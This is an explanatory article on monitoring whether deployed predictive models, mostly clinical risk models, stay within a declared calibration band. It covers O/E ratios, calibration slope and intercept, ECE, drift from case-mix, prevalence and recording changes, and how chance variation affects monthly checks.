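# Monitoring whether a deployed AI model stays within its declared calibration band, and what follows when it does not

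## What it means for a deployed model to stay calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a predictive model produces and the rates at which the predicted events occur. Suppose a model gives each of a thousand patients a 10% risk of some complication. If about a hundred of them develop it, the model is calibrated for those patients. If two hundred do, its probabilities are too low, and a hospital that used them to plan its beds will have prepared for half as many complications as occurred.

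A model can be calibrated when it is deployed and become miscalibrated later because patients, treatments and record systems change. Anyone who relies on its probabilities therefore has reason to decide in advance how far predictions may differ from outcomes, to keep comparing the two, and to stop relying on the model if the difference exceeds that limit. Statisticians have studied quite thoroughly how to make this comparison at a single point in time. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that repeating it on a model in use has received much less attention.

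### From a table to a number

Here are 1,000 invented patients, grouped by the risk a model gave them.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events expected | Events observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 30 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 140 | 14% |

The table shows perfect agreement between predicted and observed events, which is rare in real data. It also shows that calibration can only be judged across a group of patients. If a patient with a 5% risk has the event, that does not prove the model wrong, because the model predicted that 30 of the 600 patients at that risk would have it.

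Several measures summarize a table like this. In the formulas below, p is a patient's predicted probability, y is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and n is the number of patients. The observed-to-expected ratio, O/E = Σy / Σp, is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. Here it is 140/140, or 1. A ratio above 1 means that more events happened than the model predicted.

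The calibration intercept a and slope b come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions p: log-odds(y = 1) = a + b × log-odds(p), where log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. According to *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a negative intercept suggests that predicted risks are too high overall, and a slope below 1 suggests that they are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Analysts often estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1, so that it measures only the average error.

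Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the observed rate and the mean prediction in each bin, weighted by bin size: ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean y in bin b − mean p in bin b|. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, (1/n) Σ(p − y)², and does not use bins. A lower Brier score is better.

None of these measures is enough on its own. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on patients whose data had not been used to build them. One predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack. Across 38,642 patients its O/E was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but its slope was 0.72. It overestimated risk for patients it placed above 20%, but there were too few of them to change O/E much, so an operator watching only O/E would have missed the problem.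 The other model predicted the return of breast cancer within five years. Its slope was 1.10, with a confidence interval that included 1, so an operator watching only the slope would have been satisfied even though O/E was 1.27.

The bad slope may not affect treatment. Riley and his co-authors found the heart-attack model very well calibrated between 5% and 10%, the range where they expect predicted risk to change treatment decisions, and they doubt that doctors would treat a patient differently for having a very high risk instead of a high one. They criticize binning more strongly because it can hide large errors. When they split the same patients into tenths, nine of the ten groups fell below a predicted risk of 20%, and the top group, with a mean of about 40%, hid the region where the errors were worst. ECE also depends on bins, so it has the same weakness. Riley and his co-authors prefer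 to plot a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk and summarize it by the average distance between the curve and the diagonal.

"Calibrated" needs a qualifier, because Van Calster et al. distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall event rate, which O/E tests. Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread, as measured by intercept and slope. Moderate calibration requires that 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the event, and likewise at every other predicted risk. Strong calibration requires the same for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster et al. call utopian.

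### Ranking cases correctly is something else

Doubling the predicted odds for the same 1,000 patients raises a predicted risk of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 9.5% (2 to 19), 20% to 33.3%, and 50% to 66.7%. The patients' ranking by predicted risk does not change, and their outcomes are still those in the table.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half.

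| Measure | Original predictions | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| O/E | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.69 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.084 |
| Brier score | 0.102 | 0.111 |

Doubling the odds of every prediction makes the model predict 224 events where 140 occur, but doesn't change its AUROC. The calibration slope doesn't change either, because doubling the odds adds 0.69 to every log-odds.

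Calibration errors can change which patients are treated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison, in two million British patients, of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. Someone choosing only by how well the models ranked patients would have picked NICE Framingham. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

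A case from Chiayi City, Taiwan, resembles the invented one, except that the predictions were too low. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival* tested a score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The intercept was 0.71, so the real odds were about twice the predicted ones (e^0.71 ≈ 2.03). The slope was 0.90, with a confidence interval that included 1. According to the study, the score separated patients adequately, but its probabilities needed local correction before doctors could use them.

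Neural networks can be much worse calibrated. Franck and colleagues tested one that classified 10,000 images as vehicles or animals, then fitted a correction that raises the odds to a power γ and multiplies the result by δ. (With γ = 1 and δ = 2, the correction doubles the odds. In the regression above, γ is the slope and the logarithm of δ is the intercept.) They estimated δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, so a score of 99% for "vehicle" corresponds to a probability of about 66%. The correction does not change how the images rank by score, so measures of ranking could not have revealed the miscalibration.

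Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give an extreme example of miscalibration that AUROC does not detect. ADNEX, a model for the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, has an AUROC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% risk at which guidance often recommends advanced surgery. The paper classes the Brier score as an "overall" measure, which combines calibration with the ability to separate patients. An operator who sees the Brier score rise therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether calibration has failed. For example, a model that gave all 1,000 patients in the table a risk of 14% would have an O/E of 1 and an ECE of 0, but it would not separate the patients at all. Its Brier score would be 0.120,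 worse than that of the model with doubled odds.

A model's calibration can deteriorate over time even while it ranks cases as well as before. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a study that found this pattern in seven models of acute kidney injury followed for nine years.

### The declared band

Consider a hospital whose model scores 2,000 patients a month for the risk of some event, say an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. To keep the arithmetic simple, every patient receives a predicted risk of 10%, so the hospital expects 200 events a month. Before it puts the model into use, the hospital records that O/E must stay between 0.85 and 1.15. That allows for anything from 170 to 230 expected returns a month, a true rate between 8.5% and 11.5%. (With one predicted value for everybody there is no ranking to assess and no slope to estimate, which is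 why O/E can carry the whole example.)

The hospital's declared band is a range, fixed and recorded in advance, within which a named calibration measure must stay for a named population and period. If the hospital leaves the population or period open, somebody can always find a ward or a month in which the model looks fine. The limits apply to the true ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), which the hospital would find if it could score endless patients under the same conditions. One month's count only estimates that ratio and varies by chance, so 232 events in March (an O/E of 1.16) do not by themselves establish that the model has left its band.

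The closest published idea is probably the tolerance band that Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, proposes for systems such as weather forecasters and robots. The forecasts are whole distributions, so Valentin checks coverage, meaning that 95% of outcomes should fall inside the 95% prediction intervals. An engineer specifies how far short the true coverage may fall, and a statistical test returns accept or reject. Valentin objects that ECE and similar scores leave a person to decide what number is good enough, whereas a deployment specification must give a pass or fail result. A declared band partly answers this objection because it sets the acceptable values before the data arrive.

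People can easily mistake a single output outside its permitted values for a band exit. A range check will catch a risk of 1.4, or a blank, at once, without waiting for any outcome, but it doesn't measure calibration. In the hospital example, every output is 10% and passes the check whether 200 patients come back or 300, even though 300 would mean an O/E of 1.5. Guan and colleagues make a similar distinction for inputs. One corrupt laboratory value can produce a sudden, confident error, while a shift in the whole patient population tends to reduce performance gradually, and they want monitoring to cover both.

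The other is a change in calibration that stays inside the band. If the true O/E moves from 1.00 to 1.08, the hospital sees about 216 events a month instead of 200. The hospital may well want to know why, but the model still meets the hospital's standard. It would no longer meet that standard at a true O/E of 1.25, which is about 250 events a month.

The distinction matters when choosing a monitor because some monitors detect only change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which tests whether the relation between predictions and outcomes has stayed the same. By design, it treats a miscalibrated but stable model as normal. If the hospital's model had run at a steady O/E of 1.30 from its first month, it would have been outside the band the whole time, but PITMonitor would have had no change to detect. PITMonitor could, however, raise an alarm over the harmless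 move to 1.08. A hospital that wants to know whether its model is inside the band has to test that directly.

### Other names for the same work

In statistics, a "calibration band" is a confidence band around the calibration curve, which plots true event rates against predicted probabilities. It is not a standard term for a declared range. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, compute the band from the data so that, with a chosen level of confidence, it contains the true curve at every predicted value at once. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the construction from yes-or-no outcomes to others, such as counts.

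A confidence band of this sort narrows as data accumulate, while the declared band stays fixed. Dimitriadis and his co-authors recommend at least 5,000 observations to make the confidence band narrow enough to be useful. An operator can use the two together by declaring a margin ε by which the true rate may differ from the prediction, then checking whether the whole confidence band lies within ε of perfect calibration. If it does, the operator has positive evidence that the model is calibrated well enough, rather than just no evidence of miscalibration.

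Several fields work on this problem under different names. Medical researchers write about calibration drift, bank supervisors about backtesting, and regulators about post-market monitoring. Statisticians use the terms statistical process monitoring and risk tracking, and machine learning researchers use concept drift detection. These groups do not always read each other's work. Franck and colleagues note that quality engineers and drift researchers use mathematically equivalent versions of one method from 1954, which the engineers call a cumulative sum chart and the drift researchers call the Page-Hinkley test.

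Keeping a deployed model calibrated involves a sequence of steps: declare the band, measure calibration in use, detect an exit, decide whether to go on relying on the model, respond, and return the model to service when the evidence allows. The monitoring scheme of Franck and his co-authors starts at training and ends when the chart signals. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) continue the sequence from evidence to decision and back to monitoring, and they insist that organisations set the threshold for a decision in advance. Their framework is conceptual, however, and they have not tested it on deployed systems.

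## How deployed models lose calibration

A deployed model often stays the same while the conditions around it change. The mix of cases can shift, the outcome can become more common, the risk for the same kind of case can change, or staff and machines can start recording data differently. These changes affect the intercept, the slope and O/E in different ways, so an operator can use the three measures to get some idea of what has changed as well as how serious the problem is.

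One hypothetical model can illustrate all the ways of losing calibration in this section. It gives 800 of 1,000 patients a risk of 5% and the other 200 a risk of 30%. It is calibrated in both groups, with 40 events in the larger group and 60 in the smaller, for a total of 100.

### A different mix of cases

Suppose the patient mix becomes sicker, and 600 of every 1,000 patients are now in the 5% group and 400 in the 30% group. The model predicts 30 + 120 = 150 events. If the risk within each group is unchanged, 150 events occur. The event rate has risen from 10% to 15%, but O/E and the slope are still 1 and the intercept is still 0.

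The ward will still notice the change. If it treats everyone with a risk above 20%, it now treats 400 patients instead of 200. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group of the UK medicines regulator, warns of this effect and calls a change in the inputs "covariate drift".

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves the general result that a model whose predicted risk equals the true risk for every combination of inputs stays calibrated when the mix of patients changes. Because the gap between predicted and true risk is zero for every combination, the average gap is also zero, however often each combination occurs. The proof assumes that the true risk given the inputs hasn't changed, and that the new population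 contains no kind of patient that was absent from the old one.

A model with no gap for any combination of inputs has strong calibration, which Van Calster and his co-authors called utopian. The hospital in the previous section, which predicts a 10% risk for every patient, shows what happens without it. If its patients are the same 80:20 mixture, its predictions are right on average. When the mixture becomes 60:40, it still predicts 10% but 15% of patients have the event, so O/E rises to 1.5. A model can also have an error that hardly matters until the mix changes. The heart-attack model that Riley and his co-authors tested overestimated risk above 20%, where it had few patients. With more such patients, its O/E would fall below 1, even though its error for each of them would be no larger than before.

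### A more common outcome

Now suppose the event rate rises from 10% to 15% for another reason: a disease spreads, but looks the same in those who have it. Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. Let π be the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease) and x a patient's inputs. Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [P(x | Y=1) / P(x | Y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

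The first bracket compares how often sick and healthy patients show these inputs. Under label shift it does not change. Writing the equation once for the old prevalence π₀ and once for the new prevalence π₁, and dividing, gives

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A rise from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds by (0.15/0.85) / (0.10/0.90) = 1.588. This multiplier raises the odds of a 10% prediction from 0.111 to 0.176, which is a probability of 15%.

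| Old prediction | Old odds | Odds × 1.588 | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.084 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.176 | 15.0% |
| 30% | 0.429 | 0.681 | 40.5% |

If nobody corrects the model, its calibration intercept becomes ln(1.588) = 0.46 and its slope stays at 1. The invented model's O/E is 1.42 rather than 1.5 because its expected total also rises, from 100 events to about 106, while 150 occur. With more sick patients, more patients look sick, so the model places more of them in its 30% group. The better a model separates the sick from the healthy, the more of the rise its predictions capture without correction. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) similarly notes that the correction may matter little where the classes are well separated.

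According to the same paper, the problem is often present from the first day because developers add extra examples of a rare outcome to their training data. For example, a hypothetical fraud model might be trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, then used to screen payments of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent. The multiplier would be about 0.001, and a score of 90% would correspond to a 0.9% probability of fraud.

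The correction needs both the old and the new prevalence. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) gets the new one from a pilot sample with known outcomes. It then adds to every log-odds the constant that makes the average prediction equal the observed rate, which amounts to refitting only the intercept. Outcomes may take years to arrive, so some methods instead estimate the new prevalence from the model's own predictions. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested this approach in a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. The estimate became less accurate as calibration worsened, but it stayed far closer to the truth than no correction.

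Applying the correction to the wrong kind of change makes calibration worse. In both examples so far, the event rate rose from 10% to 15%. In the first, sicker patients arrived and the model had already raised its predictions to match. Multiplying its odds by 1.588 would make it predict 208 events where 150 occur, an O/E of 0.72. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) derives the same correction and argues that its assumption suits many clinical problems, where an underlying condition produces the features that doctors observe. The paper distinguishes these from predicting future outcomes, which often calls for other methods.

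Van Amsterdam turns this into a rule of thumb. Diagnosis usually predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes, so a change in case mix is a change in prevalence, which upsets the model's calibration but not how well it ranks patients. Prognosis usually predicts a later event from causes such as age. In that case the model stays calibrated when the case mix changes, though it may rank patients better or worse. In van Amsterdam's simulation, a diagnostic model is trained in a screening clinic where 20% of patients have the disease and then used in a hospital where 50% do. By the formula above, all its odds are too low by a factor of four.

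The evidence from real models covers what the rule predicts about discrimination, but not what it predicts about calibration. Across 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models, changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the rule predicts, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic. Many diagnostic models also use inputs such as age, which the disease does not cause, so the rule seems more useful for suggesting what may have gone wrong than for deciding what to correct.

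### A changed relation between inputs and outcome

When treatment improves, a patient with the same inputs has a lower risk than before. This is concept drift, and its effect on calibration depends on who benefits. If a new drug halves everybody's odds, the intercept goes to −0.69 and the slope stays at 1. If it helps only the hypothetical model's high-risk group and cuts their true risk from 30% to 15%, 70 events happen instead of 100. O/E is 0.70, and the slope falls to 0.58 because the two groups now differ by less than the model predicts. The intercept is −1.25 if an analyst estimates it together with the slope, and −0.43 with the slope held at 1.

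EuroSCORE, the best-known historical case, estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers built it in the 1990s from patients at 128 centres in eight European countries. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* gives figures by age from a national series that runs to 2016. The O/E ratios below follow from the two sets of percentages.

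| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2001 to 2011 | 5.6% → 7.6% | 4.1% → 2.8% | 0.73 → 0.37 |
| Aged 70–79, 2002 to 2016 | 7.9% → 10.6% | 5.1% → 3.0% | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| Aged 80 and over, 2002 to 2016 | 14.2% → 15.0% | 8.9% → 4.4% | 0.63 → 0.29 |

Predictions rose because surgeons operated on older and sicker patients. Actual deaths fell, whereas they would have risen too if only the patient mix had changed. They also fell within each age group, so an ageing population cannot explain the gap. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably explain much of it, and may also have made surgeons more willing to take on risky patients. Throughout the ten years of the first analysis, the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, even though by the end the model predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred.

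EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012, and according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, researchers have recently developed a EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate predictions for today's patients. EuroSCORE II can err in the other direction, by predicting too few deaths. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* followed 1,486 operations at a Latin American centre from 2019 to early 2026. EuroSCORE II predicted that 3.1% of patients would die, and 7.9% did, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 2.50. Yearly ratios ranged from 1.89 to 4.33, but each full year had only 9 to 24 deaths, so much of that variation is chance, and the study found no significant trend. The error reflects a difference between places rather than a change over time, and the model was outside any sensible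 calibration band from the start.

Several causes often act together. The kidney-injury models from the previous section increasingly overestimated risk between 2003 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues list what else changed at the US veterans' hospitals that supplied the data: the injury became rarer (from 7.7% to 6.2% of patients), patients were older on admission, more had a history of cancer or diabetes, and doctors prescribed differently. Dividing a loss of performance among such causes is still an open problem, according to Rotalinti and colleagues.

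### Changed records

A model predicts from a patient's recorded data, so measurement errors can affect its calibration. Suppose a new device reads blood pressure 10 units too high, and the invented model adds 0.02 to the log-odds for each unit. Every patient's predicted log-odds rise by 0.2, so the calibration intercept becomes −0.2 while the slope stays at 1. The model now predicts 117 events but 100 happen, which gives an O/E of 0.85, at the edge of the hospital's band. If the device instead reads too high for some patients and too low for others at random, the predictions spread out more than the real risks, and the slope falls below 1.

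Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening system that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI model had not changed. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which changes in how clinicians measured the inputs led to miscalibration in nine real examples. Even more careful measurement can cause miscalibration if the model was trained on less careful measurements.

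Measurements vary between people as well as between machines. Van Calster and his co-authors describe 40 clinicians who examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as such therapy. Van Calster and his co-authors also report a test in which seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52.

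The pneumonia labels are outcomes, and errors in outcomes make calibration harder to monitor. If the coders at the invented hospital begin to miss one event in five, the records contain 80 events instead of 100. O/E is then 0.80, outside the band of 0.85 to 1.15, although the predictions are as good as before. A new definition of sepsis or a new edition of the diagnostic codes can have the same effect.

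Even when a diagnosis code stays the same, it may carry different information in different places. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), a Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory's summary of two of its own papers, uses dementia as an example. A diagnosis after brain imaging and a specialist's examination is stronger evidence than the same code from a rushed emergency visit. The laboratory examined 17 dementia codes in Medicare hospital claims from 2016 to 2018, across more than 3,000 US counties. Non-specific codes appeared in over 75% of dementia hospitalizations in every state, and patients whose first code was specific tended to receive vaguer ones later. Coding matched the national pattern less closely in counties with more rural residents, more patients eligible for Medicaid, or more Black or Hispanic dementia patients.

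A model that treats the code as strong evidence should make predictions that are too extreme where the code is weak evidence, which would again produce a slope below 1. This is plausible, but MGH has not shown it in patients. The claims data show that coding differs between places, but the laboratory tested the effect on predictions with 3,550 synthetic datasets. It calls validation on real records the critical next step.

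### Four clinical systems after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement. The study followed four anonymous AI systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted transfer to intensive care, B sepsis, C a diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D a bad outcome within 30 days of a scan. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The organization did not change the models or their thresholds during the study. The three figures in each table cell are for validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the time after that.

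| System | Slope | Intercept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 |
| B | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 |
| C | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 |
| D | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 |

Kopanitsa calls calibration drift an "early, dominant, and clinically silent failure mode". Systems A and B fit that description, with slopes that dropped clearly in the first six months while AUROC barely moved. System C is a milder case. System D doesn't really fit, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same six months and the confidence interval for its slope still included 1. In every row, the first drop is measured from validation data to live data, so some of it may be a gap between the two that existed from the first day. The further decline after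 month six is better evidence of change over time.

It is harder to say whether the models came to predict too many events or too few. Kopanitsa reports no O/E and does not state whether the intercepts come from a regression with the slope held at 1. If they do, system A's −0.36 means it overestimated risk on average. If the regression estimated the intercept and slope together, patients given a 9% risk by system A, about its average event rate, actually had a risk of about 12%. A hospital with a band for O/E could not tell from these figures which limit the system was approaching.

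Kopanitsa also examined what changed along with the slope. The most consistent link was with missing inputs, as the slope was lower in all four systems when more inputs were missing. Late data and changes in which inputs were available showed similar links in most systems, while changes in patient demographics showed almost none. These are associations, and a monthly series gives at most 24 points per system, so two things that both worsen over time can easily look related. The study also did not separate the effect of staff acting on the predictions of A and B, which can lower the slope by itself. Still, the result gives an operator reason to check the data feed before looking for changes in patient demographics.

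### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

Rotalinti et al. suggest that abrupt drift appears within days or weeks and gradual drift over perhaps five to ten years. The drift was abrupt after the mammography update and gradual for EuroSCORE. Kopanitsa's systems fall in between, with clear losses within months.

After a sudden change, every week of delay adds more wrong predictions, so a monitor needs to weight the latest cases heavily. To detect a gradual change, it needs data from a long period. EuroSCORE's O/E fell by an average of about 0.003 a month between 2001 and 2011, too little to distinguish from chance by comparing each month with the one before. The monitor has to add up small deviations or compare each period with a fixed standard, which a declared band provides. A slow trend can also make a model out of date before anyone uses it. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome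 becomes steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model built on those data is calibrated to the middle of the period. If the rate rose from 10% to 15%, the model would predict about 12.5% on average, and its O/E would already be about 1.2 at the end of the period.

Seasonal changes in calibration recur every year. Suppose a hospital's true O/E is 1.20 from December to February, when respiratory infections are common, and 0.93 in the other months. With equal numbers of patients each month, the yearly average is 1.00. If a band of 0.85 to 1.15 applies to each month, the model is outside it for three months every year, but if the band applies to the yearly average, the model stays within it. A monitor that compares each month with the previous one will tend to give an alarm every December and March, while one that compares each December with the previous December will give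 no alarm, even though the model underestimates risk in both.

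## Choosing and declaring the band

So far the hospital in the running example has declared a measure (O/E), limits of 0.85 and 1.15, and a period of one month. Staff could still disagree about many results. If 45 of one ward's 300 patients return when the model predicted 30, that ward's O/E is 1.5, but the declaration doesn't specify whether the limits apply to a single ward. For the declaration to be usable, the hospital has to settle such questions before anybody sees the data.

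| Item | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | O/E, counting every unplanned return within 30 days |
| Population | All adults leaving the medical wards |
| Subgroups | Patients aged 80 and over, judged on the latest 2,000 of them |
| Time window | One calendar month of discharges |
| Limits | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Minimum sample | 200 expected events |
| Frequency of checks | Monthly, 30 days after the month ends |
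| On exit | Staff stop using the predictions and go back to the old discharge checklist |

The first entry has to name the measure and specify how it is calculated. In a test on synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ECE moved by up to 0.02 when only the number of bins changed, from 5 to 50. The population entry should also name the conditions under which the band holds. For a factory inspection system, *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) lists changes of camera, lighting, tooling and material as reasons to consider recalibration. A hospital's list might include a new record system or a new definition of an unplanned return.

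### Probability contracts

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes a shorter declaration, called a probability contract, for models that return a decision or a probability directly instead of writing text. The team that maintains the model publishes a calibration measure with a limit (for example, ECE at most 0.05), the population it covers (for example, English-language customer support), how often the team will verify calibration, and a fallback if the model breaches the contract, such as sending every decision to a slower model. Other teams rely on the contract when they set their own thresholds. Roitman compares it to a service agreement that promises a maximum response time.

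The origin of this version is unclear. Roitman credits it to "W. Chen and X. Li" under a different title, but *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) is by Han Chen and Yingrui Li, who use the term for a benchmark. Their contract specifies an event, the available evidence, how an output maps to a probability, and relations the probabilities must satisfy, such as the probabilities of an event and its opposite adding up to 1. The version with an ECE limit, a verification schedule and a fallback is therefore better credited to Roitman, who proposes it as a design and reports no trial.

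A contract has to state whether its limit applies to the average or to individual cases. Chen and Li sent 1,000 questions twice to Jev, a commercial decision model, with a tolerance of 0.02 for the difference between its two answers to each question. The average difference was 0.0188, within the tolerance, but only 745 of the 1,000 pairs met it.

Roitman's contract doesn't specify a sample size, and the comparison with response times makes this omission easy to miss. An operator can time each response directly, but a well-calibrated model can look poorly calibrated when judged on a small number of outcomes.

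### How much O/E varies by chance

If a model is calibrated, a patient with predicted risk p has an outcome with variance p(1 − p). For independent patients the variances add, so

standard deviation of O/E = √(Σp(1 − p)) / Σp

For the hospital this is √(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) / 200 = 13.4 / 200 = 0.067. The limits are 0.15 away from 1, or 2.24 standard deviations, and a normally distributed quantity falls at least that far from its mean about 2.5% of the time. (An exact binomial calculation gives 2.3%.) Over twelve months, a perfectly calibrated model therefore has a 1 − 0.975¹² = 26% chance of breaching the band at least once.

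A monthly check can also miss a model that has left its band. If the true O/E is 1.20, the hospital averages 240 events a month, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 14.5. A month breaches the band only if it has more than 230 events, which happens about 75% of the time, so the model appears to be within its band in about 25% of months.

Both error rates depend on how many patients the hospital counts before it applies the same limits:

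| Patients in the window | Expected events | Standard deviation of O/E | Calibrated model breaches | True O/E of 1.20 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.134 | 26% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.067 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 6,000 | 600 | 0.039 | 0.01% | 88% |
| 24,000 | 2,400 | 0.019 | almost never | 99% |

The hospital could get the figures in the third row by waiting for three months of data, but it would then rely on a miscalibrated model for longer. The calculation also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. An outbreak that brings many of them back at once makes O/E vary more than the formula predicts.

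The precision of O/E, the ratio of observed to expected events, depends more on the number of expected events than on the number of patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) plan a check of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, about 43% of whom deteriorate. They want a 95% confidence interval for O/E no wider than 0.22, which corresponds to an error of about 0.05 in absolute risk. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives the required sample as 423 patients. At the running example's 10% event rate, the same precision for O/E would require about 2,900 patients.

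Other measures need more data. In the covid-19 example, a confidence interval for the slope no wider than 0.3 requires 949 patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated checks of a perfectly calibrated model for deep vein thrombosis. The confidence interval for the slope averaged 0.46 wide with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. If the width keeps shrinking at that rate, an operator who declares a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 needs more than 500 events before the interval is even as narrow as the band.

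Calibration curves are even noisier. Riley, Snell and their co-authors drew 100 curves for the covid-19 model, each from 100 simulated patients for whom its predictions were exactly right. Where the model predicted a risk below 5%, the observed rates on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%. Under common rules of thumb, estimating the slope requires 100 events and 100 non-events, and estimating a curve requires 200 of each. Riley and colleagues treat these as starting points, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed.

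### Why ECE is too high

Chance can push O/E up or down, but it pushes ECE mostly up, because ECE takes the absolute value of the gap in each bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that on a finite sample the usual estimate of calibration error exceeds zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, sorted into ten equal bins of 100. In the bin around 45%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.050. The average absolute size of a normal deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the expected gap between the observed and predicted rates is 0.040. In the bin around 5%, the expected gap is 0.017. The average over all ten bins, which is the expected ECE, is 0.032.

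With 400 predictions instead of 1,000, the expected ECE rises to 0.050, so a perfectly calibrated model would breach Roitman's example limit of 0.05 about half the time. In other settings the same limit is far too lenient. All the hospital's predictions are 10% and fall into one bin, so the limit would allow any true event rate from 5% to 15%, or an O/E from 0.5 to 1.5. If an event happens to 1% of patients, a model that predicts zero risk for everyone has an ECE of 0.01 and passes.

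Operators can correct the estimated expected calibration error (ECE) for the upward bias that sampling noise causes. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* uses a normal distribution for each bin, centred on the observed rate ȳ with variance ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n, where n is the number of cases in the bin. The method draws new rates from these distributions, measures how much the extra noise raises the ECE on average, and subtracts that increase from the original estimate. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) calculates the same correction by integration, which is faster than drawing samples.

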